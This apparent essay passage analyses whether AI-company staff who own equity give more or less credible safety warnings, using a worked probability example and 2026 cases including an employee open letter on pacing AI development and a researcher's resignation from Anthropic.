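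Refusing equity also means a large pay cut at companies that don't offer cash instead. If only safety staff felt obliged to refuse, strong researchers who care about both safety and money might work on making models more capable instead. A company could avoid this by paying risk evaluators the same total in cash, though they would then have less to give away if the share price rose.

Employees who keep their shares may be more persuasive inside the company than those who refuse equity. When they argue that a delay is right even though it will cost their colleagues money, they stand to lose money too.

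By the same reasoning, a shareholder's warning can be more credible to outsiders. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A reviewer without shares gives the right verdict 80% of the time in either case, while a reviewer with shares warns about 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. On these illustrative figures, outsiders should respond to the two reviewers as follows.

| | Reviewer without shares | Reviewer with shares |
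|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a warning | 80% | 89% |
| Chance of danger after a reassurance | 20% | 39% |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 80% | 68% |

Outsiders should take a warning about a model more seriously from a reviewer who owns shares in the company than from one who doesn't, because the warning goes against the shareholder's interests. But the shareholder misses more dangerous models, and their reassurance is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A company that wants correct verdicts should still choose the reviewer without shares.

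A warning gains this extra credibility only if listeners think it is bad for business. Many instead suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Coxon anticipated that response in his resignation post, writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Holding no shares is probably more convincing to these listeners than speaking against one's apparent interests.

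### Warnings from staff in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries from that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Anthropic signatories alone equal about a tenth of the company's staff by the autumn.

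The list gives signatories' employers and some job titles but not their shareholdings. Most of those from Anthropic and OpenAI presumably owned equity or were earning it. The best-documented stake belongs to Dario Amodei, who signed along with several other Anthropic co-founders. Transformer had already cited a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, or $6.8 billion at its February valuation. People with large stakes in AI companies were therefore willing to say publicly that the world might need to slow the technology down.

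Signing the open letter did not require much of the AI workers, though. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI's staff were not defying their employer either, since OpenAI supported developing such tools in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

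A slowdown that applied to every company might not cost shareholders much either, because no competitor could take advantage of it. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, said there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Few shareholders would say that about their own company slowing down alone. As evidence of the signers' character, the statement seems closer to a pledge they could withdraw than to a permanent sacrifice.

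Nearly a quarter of the employees who signed, 267 people, did so anonymously, so some evidently expected signing to hurt them. The statement posed little immediate threat to the value of anyone's shares, so they may have been more worried about their jobs or their standing with colleagues. A few who gave their names went further than the statement. Swante Scholz, who works at Google and whose holdings are not public, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

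Coxon had also signed the statement, and he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints part of Coxon's post, in which he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), responded that Coxon was right about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligent systems.

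Hubinger's holdings are not public, but he probably owns shares, since he already had a senior role at Anthropic in 2024 and some equity would have had time to vest. If he does, his warning is good evidence that owning shares doesn't stop people from talking about extinction. It is weaker evidence that he was willing to lose money by speaking out. Anthropic's successful listing about ten weeks after the warning suggests that it did not deter investors.

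More is public about Coxon's holdings, though not about their value. He forfeited unvested Anthropic shares, which makes his resignation a more costly signal than those of the Google researchers. As Mills points out, they left over safety after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested. The OpenAI equity Coxon kept may have made the loss easier. It also gave him a financial reason to criticise only Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

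Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Outsiders have good reason to react more strongly to the two together. A critic who has just resigned may exaggerate the danger to justify leaving, while an employee who stays, and probably owns shares, has reasons to play it down. When both say that AI could kill everyone, neither bias easily explains the agreement, although they could still share a mistaken belief common among their colleagues.

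Coxon called Anthropic itself irresponsible, and Hubinger defended it. One would expect this disagreement if equity makes people gentler towards their employer, but also if equity has no effect, because employees who think their company is irresponsible are more likely to leave it.

Coxon's statements allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In July, when he still expected to receive Anthropic shares, he signed a statement that criticised no company. Six weeks later he gave up the shares and accused two companies of gambling with people's lives. But he had also left his job and no longer had to face his colleagues, and his opinion of the danger may have changed over the summer.
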